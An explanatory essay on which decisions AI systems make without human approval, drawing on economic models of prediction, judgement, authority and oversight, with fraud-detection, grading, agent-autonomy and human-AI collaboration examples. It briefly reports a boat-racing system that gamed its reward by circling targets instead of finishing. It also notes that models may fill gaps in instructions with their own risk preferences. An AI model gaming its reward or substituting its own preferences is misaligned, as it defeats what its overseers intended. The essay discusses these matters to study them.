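# Where AI systems make decisions on their own, and why people keep the judgement elsewhere

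## What it means for an AI system to decide on its own

An AI system decides on its own when it makes a choice and carries it out without a person approving that particular case. Examples are fraud software blocking a card payment, a chess program moving a piece, and a driverless taxi braking for a cyclist. In most open-ended matters, people keep the final choice, or at least the power to overrule the machine. Software may rank job applicants or estimate a defendant's chance of reoffending, but a manager decides whom to hire and a judge decides the sentence.

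There are competing explanations for why people leave some decisions to AI systems and keep others for themselves. Some goals are hard to write down. Errors can do serious harm, and checking for them can take a lot of work. People often know things about a case that the machine does not, courts need someone to answer for the result, and many people prefer to stay in charge. Testing any of these explanations requires first dividing a decision into parts, because a machine can take over one part while people keep the rest.

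### The parts of a decision

In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) defined prediction as using known information to generate new information, such as the chance that a payment is fraudulent. They used judgement in a narrow sense, to mean working out what each possible outcome of an action is worth. A decision also needs an action and someone responsible for the result, who takes the loss, answers the complaint or appears in court.

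Card fraud is their own illustration, and some invented numbers make it concrete. Suppose a bank earns 2 when it approves a genuine payment and loses 5 in goodwill when it refuses one. Approving a fraud costs it 100, and refusing a fraud costs nothing. Write *p* for the chance that the payment is fraudulent. On average, approving is worth 2(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, and refusing is worth −5(1 − *p*). Approving is the better choice when

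2 − 102*p* > −5 + 5*p*, that is, when *p* < 7/107, or about 6.5%.

Now suppose the software puts the chance of fraud at 5%. Approving the payment loses 3.1 on average and refusing it loses 4.75, so the bank should approve. If the bank's customers were more patient, and refusing a genuine one cost only 1, the cut-off would fall to 3/103, or about 2.9%. Refusing would then lose only 0.95 on average, so the bank should refuse. The prediction is still 5%, but the right decision has changed because the bank now puts a lower cost on annoying a genuine customer.

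The payment it refuses is also 95% likely to be genuine. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, the computer scientist Elkan (2001) pointed out that a bank can be right to refuse a large transaction that is probably legitimate. He also showed that the four payoffs in any two-way choice of this kind reduce to one number, the cut-off. In his card example, the cut-off depends on the size of the purchase because the bank is liable for the full amount of a fraud. He valued a refused fraud at $20, a refused genuine payment at minus $20, and an approved genuine payment at 2% of its amount. With these values, the bank should tolerate a 15.5% chance of fraud on a $100 purchase but only about 3.8% on a $1,000 one.

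The arithmetic is easy once the payoffs are known, but the payoffs are hard to get right. Elkan found a mistake in a table of costs that researchers had published with a set of German loan data. The table assigned the bank a cost of 1 for turning away a good borrower and 0 for turning away a bad one, although the bank's cash position is the same in both cases. With cards, a missed fraud can lead to further misuse of the card and damage the bank's reputation, while a wrongly blocked payment causes annoyance and a needless investigation. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Cost-sensitive learning* describes these costs as difficult to estimate in practice.

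Different people can also be responsible for different parts of a decision. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of software that reads a scan and predicts a 66.6% chance that a mass in the liver is benign, a 33.3% chance that it is malignant and a 0.1% chance that it is not real. Someone still has to weigh a needless biopsy against a missed cancer, and they leave open whether the radiologist or someone later in the process is best placed to do so.

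### Deciding cases and setting rules

People in a bank's fraud department can decide a great deal without looking at individual cases. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* describes five layers of control. The payment terminal checks the PIN and the balance, then blocking rules refuse some requests. Both steps take milliseconds. After a payment has gone through, scoring rules and a statistical model check it again in near real time and may block the card. Human investigators are the last layer. They work offline and can check only a few alerts a day.

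Yet the same investigators write the blocking rules. One sample rule denies any internet purchase on an unsecured website. Whoever wrote it has already decided to refuse every such payment, including those that customers will attempt next year. Investigators write the scoring rules too, but they cannot edit the statistical model, which derives its estimates from past transactions. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) describes a similar division between model and rules in retail banking, where a model scores the payment and a separate set of business and fraud rules turns the score into a decision.

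Agrawal and colleagues write that automation means "that judgment can be encoded in machine behavior". Someone works out in advance what to do in each situation, and the machine recognises which situation has arisen. The same three economists argued in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that when nobody can describe the objective beforehand, a person has to supply the judgement as cases come up. Their formal model addresses the cost of that judgement.

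Setting the rule can matter far more than deciding any one case. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise school grades on the basis of each school's past results. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Officials chose to give weight to a school's history, and that choice lowered grades without any official deciding to mark down a particular pupil. The episode is better described as a few people taking a decision away from many teachers than as a machine taking it away from people.

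*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that plan and take actions with software tools, reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. If full autonomy means that nobody sets the goal, the limits or the rules, this can be true even though software already refuses payments without a person approving each decision.

### Approval, supervision and review

People who want a say in individual cases can step in at three points. They can approve each case before anything happens. They can supervise, watching the machine act and keeping the power to stop it. Or they can review decisions afterwards, by auditing a sample or hearing complaints. Online platforms mostly rely on later review. Software makes the first decision to remove a post, and European law brings in qualified staff only afterwards, as Verfassungsblog (2025) explains.

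The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), considers oversight during operation the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before the output takes effect. But a formal right to step in may make very little difference. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, which determined how much help each would get. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when an override was proper. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade overrides. In those offices, the algorithm made the decision for most purposes.

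The EDPS draws a similar lesson from Durham, where police officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but often followed a computer's estimate of the suspect's risk of reoffending. This case is harder to interpret, because an officer who agrees with the software may be deferring to it or may have reached the same view from the file, and the rate of agreement alone is not enough to distinguish the two. It would help to know how long officers spent on each case and what they did when the estimate was wrong. Either way, the EDPS sensibly advises organisations to treat a system as if it were deciding by itself when people rely heavily on its recommendations.

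A single organisation can use several of these arrangements at once. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), gives the example of Dayos, a software company that uses an AI agent for its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. The employee who made the request confirms the fix, and a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a repair, but an engineer must approve it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. This is one firm's account of low-stakes office work, though the same three questions would work reasonably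 well in a hospital. The EDPS (2026) likewise advises organisations to match oversight to risk and accepts lighter oversight when the stakes are low.

### Autonomy as a matter of degree

Engineers have long treated autonomy as a matter of degree. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea equipment remotely. But a single scale hides the fact that a system may gather and analyse information without help and still leave the choice to a person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore asked both which functions to automate and how far to automate each.

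*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels, each named after the role left to the user. Its example is an agent asked to research the economic impact of generative AI, with the same model and tools at every level. When the user is an operator, the agent suggests search terms and waits. A collaborator edits the agent's plan and splits the work with it. A consultant gives feedback while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something risky, and an observer just watches.

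Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, because the agent's ability does not change from one level to the next. An agent that asks permission at every step would therefore not necessarily fail without it. A program that can only do arithmetic may run unsupervised for months because it has so few ways of doing harm.

### Closed, open and bounded settings

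That last example suggests that the setting of a decision may explain more than the machine does about where people let it decide alone. Five features make this easier: a stated goal, a fixed set of actions, quick feedback, mistakes that do little harm or can be reversed, and many repetitions. In a closed setting, people fix the goal, permitted actions and scoring in advance, and they can observe the results. In an open setting, unforeseen situations arise and nobody can fully state the goal beforehand. A bounded setting is part of an open one that people have narrowed, for instance with a loss cap or a mapped area, so that a machine can run alone inside it. The placements below are rough.

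| Decision | Stated goal | Fixed actions | Quick feedback | Cheap or reversible mistakes | Many repetitions | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess move | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the end of the game | Yes | Yes | Closed |
| Share trade | Mostly: profit for a given risk | Yes | Usually | Only within loss limits | Yes | Bounded |
| Driverless taxi's manoeuvre | Partly: safe, legal, prompt | Few controls, endless situations | Usually | No, a crash can kill | Yes, but few of any one emergency | Bounded |
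| Hiring | Disputed | Partly | No, months or years | No | Only for large employers | Open |
| Criminal sentence | Disputed | Largely, by statute | No, years | No | Many cases, few alike | Open |

These features do not always occur together. Sentencing is not a closed setting, even though a judge often chooses from a short legal list of penalties, because punishment, deterrence and rehabilitation can point to different terms for the same offender. An employer may hire thousands of people a year and still learn almost nothing about how the rejected applicants would have done. The card payment compares well because there are two main actions, most mistakes are small, and investigators can ring the cardholder to find out whether the alarm was false.

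Feedback and repetition help people too. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), concluded that the value of an expert's intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the expert has had a chance to learn its regularities. A setting that trains a good machine will therefore often train a good human, so human weakness cannot be the reason for letting the machine decide alone there. A more likely reason is that people in such settings can see how well the machine does before they stop watching it.

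People can also restrict the setting in which a system works. Agrawal and colleagues observe that automated trains came well before automated cars because trains run on tracks. Track limits the situations a train can meet, and mapping a district does the same for an automated taxi, though less completely. These systems are weakest when they meet a situation outside those limits. The EDPS warns that a system may register high uncertainty and carry on regardless, unless its designers have built in a way to stop or hand over. If income records contradict what a claimant declared, a benefits system should pass the file to a person, but it will do so only if someone planned for that case.

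Five kinds of evidence bear on which decisions people leave to machines, and each helps with a different question. Researchers use economic models to work out when, under given assumptions, it is worthwhile to keep judgement with a person. The record of machines in games, in markets and on streets shows what they can do alone and how tightly they had to be restricted. Usage data and surveys show what people hand over, which may differ from what they would be wise to hand over. Controlled experiments can test whether a person and a machine together do better than either alone. The law determines who must decide and who is liable, and it may reserve a decision for a person even where the machine would make fewer mistakes.

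## Economic models of judgement

Textbook decision theory starts with a person who knows what every outcome is worth but not which one will happen. The person chooses an action *x*, the state of the world turns out to be *θ*, and the payoff is *u*(*x*, *θ*). A better prediction is a better estimate of *θ*. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal and colleagues dropped the assumption that the person already knows *u*. They treated judgement as the work of discovering *u*, which takes time. This let them ask whether better prediction makes that work more or less valuable.

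### When prediction needs judgement

Suppose a traveller can book her usual cottage, which she values at 50 in any weather, or a walking trip. The summer may be hot or cool. In each kind of weather, the walking trip would be worth either 100 or −50 to her, and she does not know which until she has thought about what it would be like. In the model's notation, the safe action is worth *S* = 50, the risky one is worth *R* = 100 or *r* = −50, and the chance of *R* before any thought is *v* = 0.5. If she does not think about it first, the walking trip is worth 25 to her on average, so she books the cottage.

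If she knew the weather and had worked out what the trip would be worth in it, she would take the trip half the time and the cottage otherwise, for an average of 75. But each week she has only a chance λ of reaching an answer, and a holiday that she settles a week later is worth only a fraction δ as much. Adding up the chances of finishing in the first week, the second and so on gives

λ + (1 − λ)δλ + (1 − λ)²δ²λ + … = λ / (1 − (1 − λ)δ).

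Agrawal and colleagues write this as λ̂ and treat it as the quality of judgement. If a traveller has an even chance of reaching an answer each week, and each week's delay loses a quarter of the value, λ̂ is 0.5/0.625, or 0.8. If she knows the weather, she can therefore expect 60 (0.8 × 75) from thinking it over, against 50 from booking the cottage at once. If λ̂ were below two-thirds, she would do better to book at once.

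Suppose she does not know the weather, and the chance of a hot summer is 60%. A perfect forecast is worthless to her if she does no thinking, because she still would not know whether she would enjoy the trip. At λ̂ = 0.8, thinking is also worthless to her without a forecast. Her best plan that involves thinking is to consider hot weather and go if the trip appeals. That plan is worth 70 if the answer is yes and 50 if it is no, which averages 60, but the delay reduces this to 48, so she would do better to book the cottage straight away. With both a forecast and some thought, she gets 60. Economists call such things complements, meaning that more of one raises the value of the other.

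Very good judgement reverses this. Above a λ̂ of about 0.93, a traveller with no forecast does best to think about hot weather and then, if the trip appeals, about cool weather too. A forecast would spare her the second round of thought, but she now loses little by thinking. The forecast is worth 10 to her at λ̂ = 0.8, about 14 at 0.93, and only 12.5 at λ̂ = 1, when she loses nothing by thinking, so past 0.93 prediction and judgement are substitutes. Agrawal and colleagues describe the two as complements as long as judgement is not too difficult, but their Proposition 2 implies that the two also stop being complements when judgement is too easy.

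### Which cases go to the machine

Real decisions involve many more states, and software can recognise only some of them. Agrawal and colleagues speculatively sort the states by how often they arise. For common states, someone already knows the best action, and a programmer can code it into the machine. When a rarer state arises that software can still recognise, a person works out what to do. Software cannot recognise the remaining states, so judgement would be wasted on them and the sensible course is a safe default, which a machine can also apply.

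With the traveller's payoffs and some invented shares, the average decision is worth 69.5:

| Type of case | Share | Who decides | Value per case | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.7 | Machine, using coded rules | 75 | 52.5 |
| Rare but predictable | 0.2 | Person | 0.8 × 75 = 60 | 12 |
| Unpredictable | 0.1 | Machine, using the default | 50 | 5 |
| All cases | 1.0 | | | 69.5 |

Progress in AI could change this in two ways. If software learns to recognise the unpredictable tenth and people judge those cases, each rises from 50 to 60 and the average rises to 70.5. People then decide 30% of cases instead of 20%. If someone codes the rare cases instead, each of those rises from 60 to 75, the average reaches 72.5, and people decide no cases. Better prediction can therefore increase the number of cases people decide, while coding their judgement reduces it. Agrawal and colleagues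 think better prediction may lead to more coding, because programmers can study how people judge the new kinds of case.

They do not model the cost of coding, but adding it helps explain why rare cases would stay with people. In this example, coding gains 15 per case. If a type of case arises once in 10,000 decisions, and its rule costs 1,500 to write and test, a firm needs 100 such cases, or a million decisions, to recover that cost.

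The same passage contradicts the common belief that people will keep the most complex work. Where nobody can predict the state, a person has no advantage over a machine that takes the safe action. This argument depends heavily on having a safe action with a known payoff. A hospital could admit every patient whose symptoms it cannot explain, but beds run out and patients catch infections on wards. When the default action is risky, someone has to judge whether to take it, and the argument for leaving unpredictable cases to a machine is much weaker.

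### Better tools and full automation

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, divided judgement into two kinds. Payoff judgement, the kind in their earlier model, is knowing which action to take in a given state, as when a doctor chooses a treatment based on a diagnosis. Opportunity judgement is noticing that something could be better, as when a designer sees that a part could be lighter.

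In the 2025 model, a worker spots a chance to improve something with probability γ. She puts in effort at a cost *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, and with probability α she knows how to turn the success into a gain of Δ. Each opportunity is therefore worth *p*αΔ − *c* on average. The work ends the first time she fails to spot another. A better tool raises her chance of success for a given effort, lowers the cost of that effort, or both. This always makes opportunity judgement more valuable, because each opportunity is worth more. It may not make payoff judgement more valuable, because she may cut her effort so far that she succeeds less often.

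A machine that runs alone has to rely on judgement that people specified beforehand. Agrawal and colleagues assume that this costs it some flexibility. In slightly simplified notation, it spots opportunities with probability *a*γ and has payoff judgement *b*α, where *a* and *b* are at most 1. Full automation is then the better choice when

*a* × (1 − δγ)/(1 − *a*δγ) × (machine's net gain per opportunity ÷ person's net gain per opportunity) > 1.

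The middle fraction accounts for the fact that a machine that misses an opportunity also misses whatever would have followed from it. If δ = 1 and a person has an 80% chance of spotting each next opportunity, she will find four on average. A machine with *a* = 0.9 has a 72% chance each time and will find only about 2.6.

Suppose each opportunity brings a person 10 and costs her 6 in effort, and her total gain, net of effort, is 16. With *b* = 0.9, the machine gains 9 from each opportunity, and if it costs 0.5 to run, its total is about 21.9, so the firm should automate fully. If a tool then halves the cost of her effort, her total rises to 28, which is more than the machine's, and the firm should keep her.

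Agrawal and colleagues call it a paradox that better tools may make full automation less likely. They cite Bessen's finding that cash machines led to more people working in retail banking. They also cite AT&T, which eventually automated its call switching fully but took nearly 100 years to do so.

Tool quality enters only the person's side of the condition, so the result assumes that better technology leaves the machine's judgement, success rate and running costs unchanged. That assumption is hard to defend for language models, since the same model can help an engineer in one firm and run unattended in another. If the advance that halved the person's effort also raised *a* and *b* to 0.98, the machine's total would be about 33.8 and automation would again be the better choice. Capping *a* and *b* at 1 also rules out a machine that detects more than a person does. The paradox is more plausible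 for periods when tools improve faster than machines' judgement.

### Gaps in the instructions

Coding judgement in advance is much like writing a contract (Agrawal et al., 2018), and economists and lawyers have long studied why contracts have gaps. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) develops the comparison in detail, treating a reward function, the formula that scores an AI agent's behaviour, as a contract with the agent. A complete contract would set the right reward for every action in every state of the world.

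People almost never write a complete contract. They cannot think of every contingency, and drafting takes time. Courts cannot verify some of the things that matter, just as engineers cannot yet train a system to pursue some goals. People may also leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a counterpart in AI for each reason, and conclude that faulty reward functions are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". In one of their examples, OpenAI rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing game, and the system kept circling the targets without finishing the race.

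Rewarding whatever is easy to measure can make things worse. If schools pay teachers by test results, teachers may spend less time on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the same reasoning to driverless cars. Designers can reward speed fairly easily, but not courtesy to other drivers, and a strong reward for speed could make the cars less courteous.

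Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take their main example from Amodei and colleagues. A robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room, and it knocks over a vase in its path. A human mover on the same terms would walk round the vase, because law and custom add an unwritten term about breakages. A fixed rule against breaking vases would not be enough. If the boxes held equipment for trauma patients, the mover should probably break the vase, unless it was sacred and the patients believed that breaking it would harm their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems that can consult a community's norms, as people do, instead of relying on a built-in set.

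This explains well why designers cannot specify everything in advance, but it is a less convincing reason to keep people in charge, because a machine might be able to fill the gaps. Widely shared norms, such as not breaking vases, may be the easiest gaps to fill, since language models learn from a great deal of human writing. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives a harder example. A traveller asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, and it buys a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover. Some people would happily accept the wait to save money, so the agent needs to know whether this traveller would.

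### Small and large worlds

People may also fail to foresee some possible states of the world. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the possible outcomes and their chances, from uncertainty, where they do not. The statistician Leonard Savage limited his theory of rational choice to what he called small worlds, where people can plan for every outcome before they act. In a large world, they have to deal with each problem as it arises. *Ambiguity aversion, modern Bayesianism and small worlds* cites the economist Binmore's definition of a small world as one where people have predicted and evaluated every potential surprise beforehand.

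Gigerenzer (2023), in *Psychological AI*, argues for what he calls the stable-world principle, which holds that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data, while human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty. One of his main examples is Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu-related visits to doctors from internet searches. Google's engineers tested 450 million algorithms to find the best one. The system learned that flu is a winter illness, and when swine flu struck in the spring of 2009, it underestimated visits for months. The engineers added more variables, and it then overestimated visits in 100 out of 108 weeks. Simply using last week's figure as the prediction for this week gave an average error of 9% between 2007 and 2015, compared with 20% for Google's system.

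That is good evidence against one complicated system but little evidence for human judgement, because a machine can apply the simple rule too. The rule was, in effect, a better default. Gigerenzer also cites a test in which a neural network did best at forecasting three to four weeks ahead.

It is also hard to say where small worlds end. Gigerenzer treats chess as a stable, well-defined problem, but notes that Savage thought it ridiculous to apply his own theory to chess, which is too complex to work through. *Information Theory for Agents in Artificial Intelligence, Psychology, and Economics* places financial markets outside the small worlds, yet programs trade in them. Banks let software refuse card payments even though criminals change their methods. In both cases the world is still unstable, but people have limited how much money a surprise can cost them.

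The principle fits medicine better. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, point out that AI has succeeded there at self-contained tasks, such as detecting diabetic eye disease in images. Diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is much less self-contained. Its definition in children depends partly on whether a doctor suspects an infection. A child who is recovering can also have the same readings at a given moment as one who is getting worse. Doctors need to know how each child's condition has changed, and a system with data from only that moment would make the same prediction for both.

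### Can an AI learn what a person values?

In 2018, Agrawal and colleagues assumed that only people could supply the payoffs. They wrote that, apart from some basic experimentation in closed environments, "there is no current way for an AI to impute ...". If that is no longer true, a machine could take over some of the cases their model leaves to people.

Ellis and Huang tested this with 267 American adults, who made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and then described their preferences in writing. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 either the choices or the description and asked it to predict 13 more choices by the same person. Claude was right 74% of the time when given the choices, 71% when given the description, and 65% when given no personal information. A standard economic model fitted to each person's choices was right 75% of the time.

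An AI can infer a payoff function for simple gambles about as well as economists can. Part of the problem was that people had difficulty explaining themselves. When Claude wrote the description from someone's 13 choices, predictions based on it were right 73% of the time. Participants were also poor at telling which method worked better for them. Leaving out ties, 56% chose the more accurate one to decide for them, which was not reliably better than chance. But lotteries with stated odds and money prizes are close to a closed setting, and much easier than most tasks people might give an agent.

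Results are weaker in less familiar areas. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 new studies on subjects ranging from politics to luxury goods. The studies compared people's answers with those of digital twins, language models given each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the twins scored 0.748, the same model with no personal information scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The twins were better at showing how people differed, but their average correlation with the real answers was only about 0.2. Newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did no better.

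*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes more favourable results. In a study by Park and colleagues, twins reproduced people's answers to a national survey 86% as consistently as the people themselves did when asked again. Some of that success probably comes from answers that most people would give anyway. Peng and colleagues also warn that well-known survey questions may have been in the models' training data. Further training on human behaviour can help, but not reliably. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes work in which giving an ordinary chat model a persona did not improve its predictions about individuals. Peng and colleagues got worse results when they built twins on Centaur, a model that other researchers trained on 10 million choices from psychology experiments.

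AI systems also have trouble with everyday preferences. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best general-purpose model correctly judged which answer suited a particular user less than 76% of the time in every subject area. *JARVIS-Bench* (2026) tested 54 models on unstated preferences implied by people's daily activities. Even the newest GPT and Claude models fell well short. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same release, so some of the gap may close, but the benchmark covers only 15 people.

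The traveller's example shows roughly how accurate an AI's guesses would need to be. Suppose the forecast is perfect and an AI guesses at once whether the walking trip would be worth 100 or −50 to her. If it is right a fraction *q* of the time in either case, its choices are worth 75*q* on average. At 65% accuracy they are worth 48.75, which is less than the cottage. At 74% they are worth 55.5, which is more than the cottage but less than the 60 she gets by thinking for herself. The AI would have to be right more than 80% of the time to replace her, or more than 95% if a bad trip were worth −500 instead of −50. Because the required accuracy rises with the harm a wrong choice would do, the same AI might be good enough to choose a film but nowhere near good enough to choose an operation. These comparisons are tentative, since accuracy at predicting lottery choices may not carry over to holidays.

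An AI that cannot tell what someone wants may choose anyway. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models have fairly stable attitudes to risk, although these shift with how the options are presented. If a person's instructions leave a gap, the model may therefore fill it according to its own attitude to risk instead of theirs.

Sometimes people have no settled preference for an AI agent to infer. A 2026 post on the economics blog Knowledge Problem describes a household whose AI agent buys electricity, charges the car and adjusts the heating. The family may discover what they care about only when they see what the agent has done. This supports the idea that people have to work out payoffs, but it does not mean that they must approve each decision, because the family could let the agent run and change its settings when something annoys them.

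The 2018 assumption is now too strong as a general claim, but it still fairly describes unfamiliar choices, where an AI with hundreds of facts about someone may do barely better than one with none.

### How far the models can go

Economic models are good for testing general claims. The three-part example shows that better AI need not leave people with fewer decisions, and that complexity alone does not favour people. Researchers can also use the models to work out what would have to be true for a machine to take over, but not whether it is true, because that depends on quantities they have hardly begun to measure. In their 2025 paper, Agrawal and colleagues found little research that separated the different skills. The exception was a study by Roldán-Monés, who gave an AI tool to some participants in a university debating competition. The tool made weaker debaters clearer and helped stronger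 ones with refutation and credibility, which fits the idea that tools replace some skills and add to the value of judgement. But this is a single study, and Roldán-Monés did not set out to separate those skills from judgement.

In the 2018 model, people are also never wrong about a payoff once they have worked it out, whereas real employers and doctors can think for a long time and still make mistakes. Predictions in the basic model are perfect too, so nobody has to spend time checking them. Other economists see the need for this checking as the more lasting limit on automation.

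The 2018 model also has only one decision-maker, as the paper acknowledges. An AI that knew exactly what an employer wanted would still not account for what the job applicants wanted, and the employer's payoffs cannot determine how much say the applicants should have. The models also put no value on making the choice oneself. The traveller gets a payoff of 100 from a good walking trip whether she or a machine chose it, even if she would much rather plan her own holidays.

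## Economic models of authority, effort and checking

The traveller has good reason to think carefully about her own holiday. An employee choosing on a firm's behalf may have slightly different aims from the firm's, and may not work hard to find out which option is best. She may work even less if an AI system will probably find an answer anyway. So a firm's decision about who has the final say also affects how much effort its staff put into learning about the options.

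### Effort and the final say

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) studied this problem in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* by adapting a 1997 model from the economists Aghion and Tirole. In the original model, a manager and a subordinate can each put in effort to learn what a set of projects is worth. In the adapted model, the manager has an AI that does the manager's share of this work at no extra cost.

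The firm gets *B* from its best project but only α*B* from the employee's favourite. The other projects are bad enough that the firm and the employee would both rather do nothing, which is worth zero, than pick blindly. The AI learns the payoffs with probability *E* and, if it does, selects the firm's best project, which gives the employee a fraction β of what her favourite would. She learns the payoffs with probability *e*, and each increase in *e* takes more effort than the last.

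An employee with authority chooses her favourite if she has found it and otherwise accepts the AI's suggestion. If the AI has authority, the firm uses her suggestion only when the AI has found nothing. On average, the firm gets

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* under AI authority, and *e*α*B* + (1 − *e*)*EB* under human authority.

When the AI has authority, a person's effort matters only if the AI has failed. If she has authority instead, she can also gain from effort when the AI has succeeded, because she can replace its choice with one she prefers. She therefore works at least as hard when she has authority as when the AI does. Athey and colleagues warn that AI authority can tempt people to "fall asleep at the wheel".

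In their simplest special case, her effort costs *e*²/2 and her favourite project is worth 1 to her. She then chooses *e* = 1 − *E* under AI authority and *e* = 1 − β*E* under her own. Suppose *B* is 100, α is 0.8, β is 1 and the AI succeeds half the time:

| Arrangement | Chance the employee learns the payoffs | Calculation | Firm's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has authority | 0.5 | 50 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 80 | 70 |
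| Employee has authority | 0.5 | 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 50 | 65 |
| No AI | 1 | 1 × 80 | 80 |

The firm does best without the AI. The employee then always finds a project, because she knows that nothing will happen unless she does. With the AI, she tries half as hard, and a quarter of the time neither of them finds a project. The firm gets an average of 70 if the AI has authority and 65 if she does. The difference comes from the quarter of cases in which both find a project, when the firm gets 100 if the AI has authority and 80 if she does.

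Here she works equally hard under either arrangement, because with β at 1 she is just as happy with the AI's choice as with her own. If she valued its choice only half as much, she would raise *e* to 0.75 to avoid it, and the firm would get 72.5 under her authority against 70 under the AI's. With these numbers, human authority is the better of the two whenever β is below two-thirds. (The paper gives a condition under which the AI should always have authority in this special case, but that does not follow from its own payoff formulas.)

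A better AI can also make the firm worse off. Under AI authority and with the same payoffs, the firm's average falls from 80 to 68.75 as *E* rises from zero to 0.375, and exceeds 80 again only once *E* passes 0.75. A firm that buys a mediocre system and gradually improves it could lose money for some time before it gains any.

This result depends heavily on how good the employee is without help. In the special case, she never fails when she works alone. If her favourite project were worth only 0.6 to her, she would succeed 60% of the time alone, and the firm would get 48. Giving authority to an AI that succeeds half the time would raise that to 62, even though she would make less effort. Athey and colleagues also leave out pay, which a firm could use to reward effort directly. The warning is therefore most relevant to firms where staff already do the job well and their effort is hard to observe.

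Athey and colleagues identify four types of AI that a firm might want, depending on who has authority and whether the firm benefits from improving the machine:

| | Firm wants the best AI it can get | Firm prefers a worse AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI has authority** | Replacement AI: close to perfect, so the employee's effort hardly matters | Unreliable AI: good, but kept below its potential so that employees stay alert |
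| **Employee has authority** | Augmentation AI: fairly weak, used by people who share the firm's aims and do not slacken much | Antagonistic AI: biased towards choices that employees dislike, so that they work to avoid them |

The antagonistic type is the strangest, because the firm gains from an AI that gives worse advice. In the example above, the firm got 65 under the employee's authority. If half of the AI's suggestions are instead for a project worth 80 to the firm and nothing to her, she raises *e* from 0.5 to 0.75 and the firm gets 71.25. Athey and colleagues name no firm that has done this on purpose. Hiding the AI's answer until the employee has given her own would not help in their model, because she puts in less effort when she expects a fallback, before she has seen any answer.

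### Counting the same evidence twice

People who work hard can still make mistakes when they combine their own view with an AI's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one, considered alone, means a 6.5% chance of disease. If both flag the same patient, and they relied on separate evidence, the chance is 83.1%.

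Now suppose both flags come from the same X-ray, and the AI reads it exactly as the doctor does. The second flag adds no information, so the chance that the patient is ill is still 6.5%. A doctor who assumes the two flags are independent will put it at 83% and may treat a patient who is probably healthy. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect, and they have found it in laboratory experiments and in financial decisions.

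In the formal model, someone has to estimate an unknown quantity, and the loss is the square of the error. The amount of evidence is measured by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. Write τ₀ for what everyone knows at the start, τ_H for the person's own evidence and τ_A for the AI's, and let *T* be the sum of all three. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The average losses are:

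- person alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_H)
- AI alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_A)
- person who uses the AI and double-counts: 1/*T* + 2λτ_A/*T*²

The last line starts with the loss she would have if all the evidence were separate, and then adds a penalty for the overlap. The AI alone does better than this person when

2λτ_A(τ₀ + τ_A) > τ_H*T*.

If τ₀ and τ_H are both 1, the formulas give these thresholds for τ_A:

| Share of the AI's evidence the person already has | AI improves the person's decisions | AI alone does best |
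|---|---|---|
| 10% | Always | Above 5.7 |
| 25% | Always | Above 2.6 |
| 50% | Always | Above 1.4 |
| 60% | Above 0.4 | Above 1.2 |
| 70% | Above 0.8 | Above 1.06 |
| 85% | Never | Above 1 |

With little overlap, an AI needs several times as much evidence as the person before it does better alone. With a lot of overlap, a weak AI makes the person perform worse, and a slightly stronger one should replace her. At 85% overlap, the two should not work together, however accurate the AI is.

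The threshold also depends on the person. If her own evidence were twice as precise, the threshold at 50% overlap would rise from 1.4 to 3. If she could discount the shared evidence perfectly, there would be no threshold, because she would always add whatever information the AI lacked. Amin and colleagues therefore suggest training people to account for overlap, designing screens that separate new information from what the user already knows, and building AI systems to predict what people miss.

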